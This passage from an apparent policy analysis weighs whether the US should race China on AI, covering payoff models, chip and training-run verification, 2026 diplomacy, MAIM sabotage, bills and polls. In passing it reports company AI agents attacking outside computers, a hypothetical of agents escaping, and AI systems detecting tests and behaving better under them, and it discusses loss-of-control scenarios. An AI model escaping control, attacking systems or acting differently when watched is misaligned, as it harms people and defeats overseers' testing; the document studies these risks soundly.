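The games also differ in whether trusting China gives the United States a reason to hold back. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, then in the assurance game holding back is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one half, so the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth more even when the United States is certain that China will hold back.

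If racing carries a serious risk of catastrophe, the assurance game describes the situation better, because a country that loses control of its AI suffers along with everyone else. But governments act on what they believe, and Trump has said that the catastrophe won't happen, so the first table fits his position. The warnings from Xi and the Chinese regulator fit the second table better, as does the lack of an obvious state sprint to AGI.

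Xin's objection to treating the two countries alike can be expressed in numbers. If both stopped today, the United States would keep its lead, so joint restraint is probably worth less to China. Suppose it is worth 1 point to China instead of 3, while racing alone is still worth 2. China would then race even if it were certain that the United States would hold back.

An agreement might therefore have to offer China something in return, such as easier access to chips for civilian uses. The tighter chip controls in Amodei's plan would give American companies more room to slow down alone, but would make a joint slowdown less attractive to Beijing.

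### What inspectors could check

Verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, can give each country in the assurance game enough confidence to hold back. It also helps in a prisoner's dilemma that continues for years, because each country can threaten to resume racing if it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats gets 4 points instead of 3 for every year that nobody notices, then 2 instead of 3 for every year afterwards in which both countries race. It therefore loses more than it gains if the other side discovers the cheating quickly, unless its head start is enough to win outright.

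Inspectors could most easily start with chips, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. They could compare its sales records with the chips they find in data centres. They would have more trouble counting chips that China makes for itself or smuggles in.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. One with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 150 megawatts of electricity, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and electricity records can show when a site is running.

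It is much harder to find out what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check for large training runs.

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights, the numbers that make up the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps records of how it trained the model.
3. Inspectors take the snapshots from a sample of chips and check that the records account for them.
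4. They also track sales of chips, so that nobody can secretly collect enough untracked ones for a large training run.

The scheme would require both governments to accept intrusive inspections. The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory for decades before letting American inspectors into missile sites under a 1987 treaty.

Some kinds of progress would escape even these checks. A researcher can think of a better training method, or a company can steal one, without using a data centre. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Reinforcement learning can also be hard to detect, because much of it consists of running a model repeatedly, which can look like ordinary use.

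A limit on the largest training runs would be easier to verify than a limit on how fast AI improves itself. The limit on training runs might hold for some years, but inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects as algorithms improved. People who say an agreement with China is impossible to verify should say which agreement they mean.

### What the talks have produced

The two governments have started to talk about AI, though not about slowing it down. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is a reason to take part even if China is racing.

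The first session took place in New York in September, during trade negotiations led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of the countries' regular trade consultations. This link to trade gives the AI talks the attention of senior officials but also exposes them to trade disputes.

After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, and Beijing confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The governments agreed to discuss risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would happen "by November", while Beijing said "in November".

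If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, for example, an early warning through the channel might keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. The channel would not slow either country's AI development, so competition with China is no reason to oppose it.

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent's speech on 11 November, in which he described the channel as still being established. He also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This could become a modest first step towards verification, since inspectors from both countries would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous model.

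On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting was the promised exchange or whether a separate session of the AI dialogue took place that month.

Bessent announced the main result after he returned, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would go well beyond the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Xinhua reports only Xi's general remark about human control of AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government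 has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and the two still have to decide which operations count as major.

Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said of AI that "we have to be careful". As far as public statements show, neither government has offered to slow down if the other does, so nobody has yet tested whether China would accept. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

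## Does racing raise the catastrophic risks?

Officials who reject safety rules for fear of falling behind China mostly treat the race and the danger of catastrophe as separate problems. Critics answer that racing makes catastrophe more likely, because a country that is racing takes fewer precautions and pushes its rival to do the same. If the critics are right, a country that refuses a safety rule to race loses the rule's protection and also adds to the danger.

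### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) put this reply into mathematical form by modeling *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
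4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* determines how much skill matters. If *μ* is small, the teams are about equally able, and whichever takes the fewest precautions wins.

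Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, every team chooses

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

In an example with two bitter rivals (*e* = 1, *μ* = 1.5), both teams start at complete safety. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 / 1.5, or about 0.0067. This is worth about 0.0067 to the team, because the rival would otherwise have won. The team also loses 0.005, because it adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Both teams therefore gain by cutting safety. As they keep cutting, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to cause a disaster. At *s* = 0.75, the gain from a further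 0.01 cut has shrunk to 0.005, the same as the loss, so they stop. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 25%.

Teams that know more behave differently. A team that knows only its own capability chooses *s* = *c* / (*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), so weak teams take the biggest risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins with *s* = *Δ* / *e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up. (Safety cannot exceed 1 in either case.) With *μ* = 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

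| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 0.5** | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Less enmity always makes the outcome safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With the importance of skill set at *μ* = 4 and enmity at *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

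Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's progress, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This counts against trying to calm the race by measuring it, and research institutes now publish the gap between American and Chinese models. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

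The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes, rather than proves, that precautions slow teams down and that skipping them causes disasters, and Abiri disputes that safety rules slow companies much. It also leaves out laws, agreements and safety research that one team could share with another. Only the winner in the model can cause a disaster, and all the teams have the same preferences, so none is reckless by nature. The model does show that teams that dread disaster can still make one likely, without improving any team's chance of winning.

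### Have companies cut corners?

Some AI companies have behaved much like these teams. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a "superalignment" team, meant to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company never kept its promise. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

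In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check new models for dangers, down from months. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may be partly true, but automated tests find only the problems someone thought to test for.

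OpenAI also rewrote its safety framework that month. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements, which could mean relaxing them, if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to make it only if doing so did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is probably the clearest case. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the formula *s* = *Δ* / *e*, in which the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Anthropic did delay its next training run that November, when it was arguably ahead.

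Competition has sometimes also pushed companies toward caution. OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some training in the summer of 2026, and when Amodei promised to admit independent evaluators, Altman made the same promise within days. But the pauses came after the companies' own agents had attacked outside computers, so they are better evidence that companies react to accidents than that they prevent them.

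None of these cases has much to do with China. OpenAI and Anthropic worry most about each other and Google. An official who cites China to block a law that would bind all three companies therefore leaves the domestic race, and any danger it causes, in place.

### When a country would choose to hold back

Competition between states raises the stakes because the loser has to fear domination as well as lost sales. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, adapts the earlier model to two countries deciding whether to race to superintelligence or pause. The New Indian Express based its warning on this model when it said that the country that is behind may speed up while the leader pauses.

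A safe win is worth 1 to a country, and loss of control is worth −*C*. In the harshest version, losing the race safely is worth 0. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, while a winner that paused has none. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

Suppose the two countries are equally capable and fairly sure what it would take to build superintelligence. Either could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing while the other paused. Under the formulas, both countries then race if *C* is below about 1.6. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each does best to copy the other, so they may both pause or both race. If *C* is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

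A clear leader has more reason to hold back. Suppose it has a 90% chance of winning if both countries race. If it pauses while its rival races, its chance of winning falls to about 67%, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 5%. Pausing is worthwhile once *C* reaches about 1, when losing control would be about as bad as winning would be good. The follower keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.7, because it would probably lose if it held back.

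This contradicts the common claim that a country should never slow down unless its rival does. It also depends heavily on the assumption that pausing removes all the danger. If a pause only reduced the risk from 15% to 10%, the leader would give up the same chance of winning for much less protection. Governments also act on the danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues find that this perceived danger has risen since 2023, citing Biden's executive order and the 2023 safety summit in Britain. Trump has since revoked the order and dismissed the danger.

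### A prize that makes the race more dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing from the premises used to justify it. They accept that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that these beliefs make the race dangerous at every stage.

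If winning the race would bring total military superiority, China has reason to treat an American project as a threat to its existence and to attack it before it succeeds. China might hold back for three reasons. It might not realise what was at stake, but then it would not be racing either. It might not know about the project, but the enormous data centres required would be hard to hide. Or it might think it could win, but only if the race were so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

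Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal the results, the American lead will not last, but if it cannot, China has more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes the winner of an AI race would gain a decisive advantage should worry more about losing control of the winning system, though they do not estimate how likely that is. A system that could overpower every army would be catastrophic if it escaped. It could only be that far ahead of its rivals if AI improved extremely fast, because slow progress would give others time to copy it. Very fast progress would also leave developers little time to find out whether their methods of control still worked.

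If the United States won the race and its AI system gave it an advantage over foreign armies, the few people in charge of that system would have the same advantage over other Americans. A president, general or chief executive could use it to seize power, and the country might lose the democracy it had raced to protect.

The argument is strong against someone like Bessent, who says that nothing else would matter if China won. It is much weaker against an official who wants a healthy AI industry and a general technological edge. Katzke and Futerman recognise this, and they think the United States can pursue such an edge without racing to superintelligence.

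Their argument for the proposed solution is weaker. They describe the situation as an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But this threshold depends on the 10, which they chose. A government that valued mutual restraint at 3 would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back.

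Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also revise the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma that they use to present the case for racing. They lower the value of racing together from 2 to 1 because of the danger, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring domination. Holding back together is still worth 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is correct only for strict dominance, because on these numbers a country that races never does worse than one that holds back, and does better if its rival races. Any doubt about whether the rival will hold back would therefore be enough reason to race. Holding back is better against a rival that also holds back only if racing alone is worth less than 3. They come close to saying this in a note, where they suggest that extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination.

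### How preparing for a rival could start a war

AI could make the security dilemma more dangerous than in past arms races, because a rival's strength is so hard to judge. Countries can't measure the capability of a rival's secret model the way they can count its planes. Rendall and colleagues add that one country may have secretly broken into the other's military networks in advance. Both countries could then enter a crisis expecting to win.

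They see three dangers in a race and consider losing control of AI the most serious. The simplest is that the United States might lose the race, especially if speeding up provokes China to do the same.

The third danger is war. AI might help to find the submarines and mobile launchers that a country would use to strike back after a nuclear attack. Even a mistaken belief that it could might lead a government to fire early in a crisis. Governments might also let machines make more military decisions because people would be too slow. The Soviet Union built a system, known as the "dead hand", that could launch its missiles with little human involvement if an attack had killed its leaders. A country falling behind might be tempted to do something similar with AI.

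Rendall and colleagues qualify this argument by citing the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. They also doubt that a government would risk nuclear war over a technology that many politicians still consider science fiction, though that would change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Politicians' disbelief therefore makes war less likely for now, but it also makes governments less careful about losing control of AI.

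### Why a rival might sabotage the leader

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. A government has reason to stop the project whether or not it would succeed, because a rival that lost control of its AI would endanger every country, and one that kept control could dominate the rest.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to disable the project. They might begin with secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. The paper argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also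 considers MAIM a possible default, and adds that rivals might attack the supply of chips. The threat alone might deter governments from projects that would alarm their rivals.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against doing so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The episode suggests that a government may be tempted to attack a rival's programme and still choose not to.

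Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how stable MAIM would be. Bombing a data centre would not stop developers from finding better algorithms. If companies learn to resist cyberattacks, missiles may be the only threat left. A government could also attack a data centre that it wrongly believed was being used to develop superintelligence. They think deterrence might still gain some time for safety work, but they can't tell whether deterrence or a race would bring the greater risk of nuclear war.

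If sabotage is easy, the competition argument is somewhat weaker for two reasons. The United States could not count on turning a lead into dominance, because China would interfere, and falling behind would be less disastrous for the United States, because China could not count on dominance either. If sabotage is hard, a lead is more valuable and the usual reasons for racing are stronger.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a sprint for sole control of superintelligence, but not AI development in general. They want the United States to keep competing, to make more of its own AI chips and to adopt AI in its armed forces. They think voluntary pauses by companies will not end the rivalry.

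### The lead as a safety margin

Aschenbrenner draws the opposite lesson from the danger of a close race, because only a country well ahead would have time for the extra alignment work he recommends. He would do that work during the "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly improve their successors. A month of research then might achieve much more than a month now, because researchers would be studying the systems they needed to control.

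The models partly support him. In Armstrong's version with full information, the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead. Roussel and colleagues find the temptation to race greatest when the two countries are level. So a rule imposed too early could do harm, because it might use up the American lead on systems that were not yet dangerous and leave the United States and China level when dangerous ones arrived.

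Aschenbrenner's critics doubt that a lead gained by racing would last until it was needed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and that only level 5 would stop the most determined attacks by a powerful state. China could therefore steal a model and erase much of the lead at once. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's argument also requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a war. It would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting an American safety regime, or overthrow the Chinese government without causing unacceptable harm.

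Racing also gives researchers less time with each generation of AI. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to study a model, or use it for safety research, before a more capable one replaces it. Aschenbrenner can answer that the early generations matter less and that he would slow down for the later ones. He would then have to be sure of recognising the right moment, which is harder because AI systems can increasingly detect tests and may behave better during them.

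Aschenbrenner's plan also needs a government that can halt AI projects. Much safety research consists of tests that warn of danger, and a warning is useless if nobody can act on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this point from the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who calls the ability to hold AI back "capability restraint". A country that has rejected every safety rule to move faster will have no auditors to raise the alarm and no legal power to halt a project. Anyone who wants to use the lead for safety later should therefore support creating both now. The auditors and emergency "kill switch" in the FRONTIER Act would fit Aschenbrenner's plan quite well.

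The other argument for staying ahead is that China would be a less careful winner. DeepSeek's model did poorly on questions about biological weapons, which gives this some support. But how careful a winner is depends partly on how close the race was. An American company six weeks ahead of its nearest competitor might take more risks than a Chinese company a year ahead.

The United States can also make a Chinese victory safer without changing the pace of its own AI development. During the Cold War it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to the alignment problem in the same way, because no government wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence. But some alignment techniques also make models more useful, so the United States would have to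 choose which to share.

### When would racing be worth it?

Whether to accept the extra danger depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be compared with a catastrophe. The numbers below are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of a Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Without safety rules** | 10% | 20% |
| **With safety rules** | 7% | 30% |

The rules lower the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points and raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 10. Let *C* be the harm of a catastrophe and *L* the harm of a Chinese lead, leaving aside for now any effect it has on the chance of catastrophe. Rejecting the rules is better when

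10 × *L* > 3 × *C*,

which means that a Chinese lead must be more than 0.3 times as bad as a catastrophe. If a catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm and a Chinese lead as 20, the expected harm is 14 without the rules and 13 with them, so the rules are worth having. If a Chinese lead counts as 50, the figures are 20 and 22, and racing is better.

A Chinese lead could be less than 0.3 times as bad as a catastrophe, because it would not necessarily bring permanent domination. Suppose a lead had a one in ten chance of ending in permanent worldwide tyranny, such tyranny would be as bad as a catastrophe, and a lead that ended any other way would do little harm. A Chinese lead would then be about 0.1 times as bad as a catastrophe, and the rules would clearly be worth having. If the chance of tyranny were one in two, the ratio would be about 0.5, and rejecting the rules would be right.

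The ratio also depends on whose interests count. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead. For humanity, extinction is far worse than Chinese domination. The physicist Arthur Compton took that view of the atomic bomb, saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending the human race.

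Now suppose that a Chinese lead makes a catastrophe more likely because Chinese developers take less care. The 10% and 7% are then the chances of catastrophe if the United States stays ahead, and a Chinese lead adds *d* percentage points to either. The rules still make American AI safer, but they also make a Chinese lead more likely.

| Points added by a Chinese lead (*d*) | Catastrophe without rules | Catastrophe with rules | Racing pays if *L* / *C* is above |
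|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 7% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 12% | 10% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 14% | 13% | 0.1 |
| 30 | 16% | 16% | 0 |

When the difference in risk between the two countries reaches 30 percentage points, the rules no longer reduce the danger, and beyond that they increase it. This is the safe-leader form of the competition argument, but on these assumptions it requires a very large difference. China would have to run a 40% risk of catastrophe where an unregulated United States ran 10%. A smaller difference makes racing more attractive, but someone who relies on it must still show that a Chinese lead would be bad for other reasons.

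The security dilemma, by contrast, weakens the case for racing. If China speeds up because the United States has rejected the rules, the chance of a Chinese lead without them might be 25% instead of 20%. The rules would then raise that chance by only 5 percentage points. With *d* back at 0, racing would be worthwhile only if the ratio were above 0.6. If the race also added one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophic war, the threshold would be 0.8.

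How much a rule slows development matters just as much. A long pause in training might realistically raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 10 percentage points. An audit that runs while development continues might raise it by 1 point and lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 point. Rejecting the audit would then make sense only to someone who thought a Chinese lead was worse than the catastrophe.

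## Which officials reject the argument, and what do voters think of it?

Several lawmakers reject the competition argument but still want the United States to stay ahead of China. They disagree with Trump and Johnson about what staying ahead requires, or about which kinds of AI are worth racing to build.

### Two races with China

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard doubts about racing, although members of both parties insisted at its hearing on 25 June 2025 that the United States must lead in AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, said China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI". Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation", according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

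Some members also worried about safety. Krishnamoorthi said that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe, and that he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, told the witnesses that safety and speed seemed to him "conflicting values" and asked how much pursuing safety would reduce the country's chance of winning.

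The witnesses disagreed. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, was more afraid that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that could go wrong, and he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation. He was wrong about Chinese officials, since China's internet regulator had published a warning about losing control of AI in September 2024.

Jack Clark of Anthropic and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, thought that mild rules now would protect the industry from harsh ones later. Clark said that an accident in the absence of federal rules would lead to "really, really extreme overregulation." Beall blamed a similar overcorrection for America's shortage of nuclear power. Their argument assumes that rules can hold a country back. The nuclear example is only partly convincing, because high construction costs and cheap gas also held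 reactors back.

Beall, who used to work on AI policy at the Pentagon, told the committee in his opening statement that the United States was in two races with China. One was for commercial, military and political advantage. He wanted to win it through "deregulation and acceleration", by getting the armed forces to adopt AI faster, and by making it harder for Chinese military researchers to buy, steal or download American technology.

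The other race is towards superintelligence, and Beall said it "cannot be won – only survived". He wanted the United States to be open to a narrow dialogue with Beijing about superintelligence, and perhaps to a treaty if each side could verify what the other was doing.

This suits politicians who are hawkish on China, because they can oppose superintelligence without giving up export controls, military AI or their objections to most commercial rules. They do not have to trust Beijing, since any deal depends on verification. They can also present the deal as a way to stop a hostile state from building something that would endanger Americans.

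Invoking China in support of a limit on superintelligence, as Beall did, also has a tactical benefit. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, on an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Beall disputes only one of the competition argument's four premises, the comparison of harms, and only for superintelligence. He argues that if whoever builds it loses control of it, an American victory is as bad as a Chinese one. He supported this by citing the fears of Nobel laureates and of the developers themselves. Someone who expects American developers to keep control will want more evidence.

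The bigger difficulty is that companies use the same models in both races. A company can sell a model to banks and the Pentagon and also use it to build the next one, so deregulating the first race could speed up the second. To separate them, Congress would need a limit that developers could recognise before they crossed it. Beall's statement did not include such a limit, but Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement is one candidate.

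### Testing at home while holding China back

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test AI systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that refused to take part could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

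The dangers the department would assess include loss of control and adversaries' use of AI as a weapon, so rivalry with other states is one reason for the tests. A government that knows what its own companies' models can do can better protect those models and prepare for a rival's version.

Hawley is hawkish on China, and in January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut off trade and joint research in AI between the two countries. Like the Biden administration, he wants both restrictions on China and requirements at home, which is a good answer to the worry that domestic requirements would shrink the American lead. If testing delayed American companies by a month or two, tighter chip controls might add more than that to their lead. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly the Department of Energy could carry out the tests.

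Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, denies that sensible rules would make the country lose its lead in AI. On 26 November 2025, she and more than 70 other House Democrats wrote to the leaders of Congress to oppose the moratorium on state AI laws. They said it was "simply wrong" to think that addressing AI's risks was "incompatible with U.S. leadership in AI". They argued that clear rules give people the confidence to use new products.

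In their letter, Matsui and her colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 and that OpenAI and Meta had spoken well of it. Companies rarely praise a law that threatens their business, so this is decent evidence that SB 53 is easy to follow, but it does not show that the law makes American AI better or more popular. This answer to the China argument also works only for light rules. Nancy Pelosi, who signed the letter, had opposed the heavier SB 1047 a year earlier.

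### A pause, a ban and a treaty

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a strict bill. Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The Standard and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describe how it would work.

1. The bill covers AI systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year.
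2. Development of these systems would stop until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. In the meantime nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased.
3. After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system.
4. Superintelligence would be illegal permanently. The definition includes AI that surpasses people in most fields and AI that could destroy or disempower humanity.
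5. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The threshold is a tenth of Hawley and Blumenthal's. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach it in roughly three days, so the pause would affect many models besides the most advanced ones. Taken literally, the ban on modifying these models would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw, unless the bill makes an exception.

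The pause has no end date. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the 2002 law that created it, but it mostly combined existing agencies. A department that had to recruit AI specialists and write rules for them to enforce could easily need more than a year. That is longer than most estimates of the American lead, so the sponsors need a good answer to the question about China.

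Sen. Bernie Sanders and Casar answer that China must stop developing superintelligence too. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders' office lists international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls as ways to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Casar said the aim was that "no one, anywhere, builds AI too powerful for humans to control", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

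Sanders often compares an AI deal with China to nuclear arms control. He told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had been smart enough to negotiate a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Ten days before he introduced the bill, he called on Trump to negotiate a pause and a ban on superintelligence with Xi. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* also quotes Chang Jun Yan, a scholar of military affairs in Singapore, who thought a deal would be "next to impossible" because both states consider AI central to their security.

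Reagan's 1987 treaty is a good precedent for a joint pause but a poor one for the Sanders and Casar bill. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles together, after the United States had spent four years deploying new ones in Europe. The bill would start an American pause whether or not China had agreed to anything. A version closer to Reagan's approach would make the pause take effect once China accepted one too, but it would also let China block the pause by refusing.

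Sanders could reply that the danger is too urgent to wait for Beijing. He has asked, if leading scientists fear that AI could escape human control, "shouldn't we do everything in our power to prevent it?" Like Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China won, this implies that preventing one disaster justifies any increase in the chance of another.

Democrats won both chambers in November, which somewhat improved the prospects of Sanders's bill. A Democrat will replace Ted Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which received the bill. All pending bills lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, and Sanders intends to reintroduce his then, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original House sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the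 Democratic agenda on "day 1".

But a Democratic majority would not guarantee enough votes for a pause. Sam Liccardo used the competition argument against a halt to data centres, and Lori Trahan has focused on audits. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. An audit bill with a Republican sponsor, such as the FRONTIER Act, looks much more likely to become law.

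### What voters choose when they have to choose

Polls regularly find that Americans want AI rules, but most polls do not test the competition argument. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The institute, which campaigns for AI safety, did not ask these voters whether they would still want the standards if that meant China took the lead in AI.

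*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in an Associated Press-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could want both. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that a poll for a coalition of artists also found guardrails more popular than leading China in technology.

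In 2025 Gallup found that 80% of adults would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, although 79% wanted the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The question about rules mentioned slower development but not China.

China did feature in four polls. TIME reported one by the AI Policy Institute from June 2024, and Fox News' survey, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, followed in December 2025. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a 2026 poll by Change Research. The research firm Public First ran another for Politico that year, just after Amodei called for a slowdown, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives its figures.

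| Poll | Who answered | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | American voters | A careful approach, or being the first country to get extremely powerful AI | 75% for care |
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for care |
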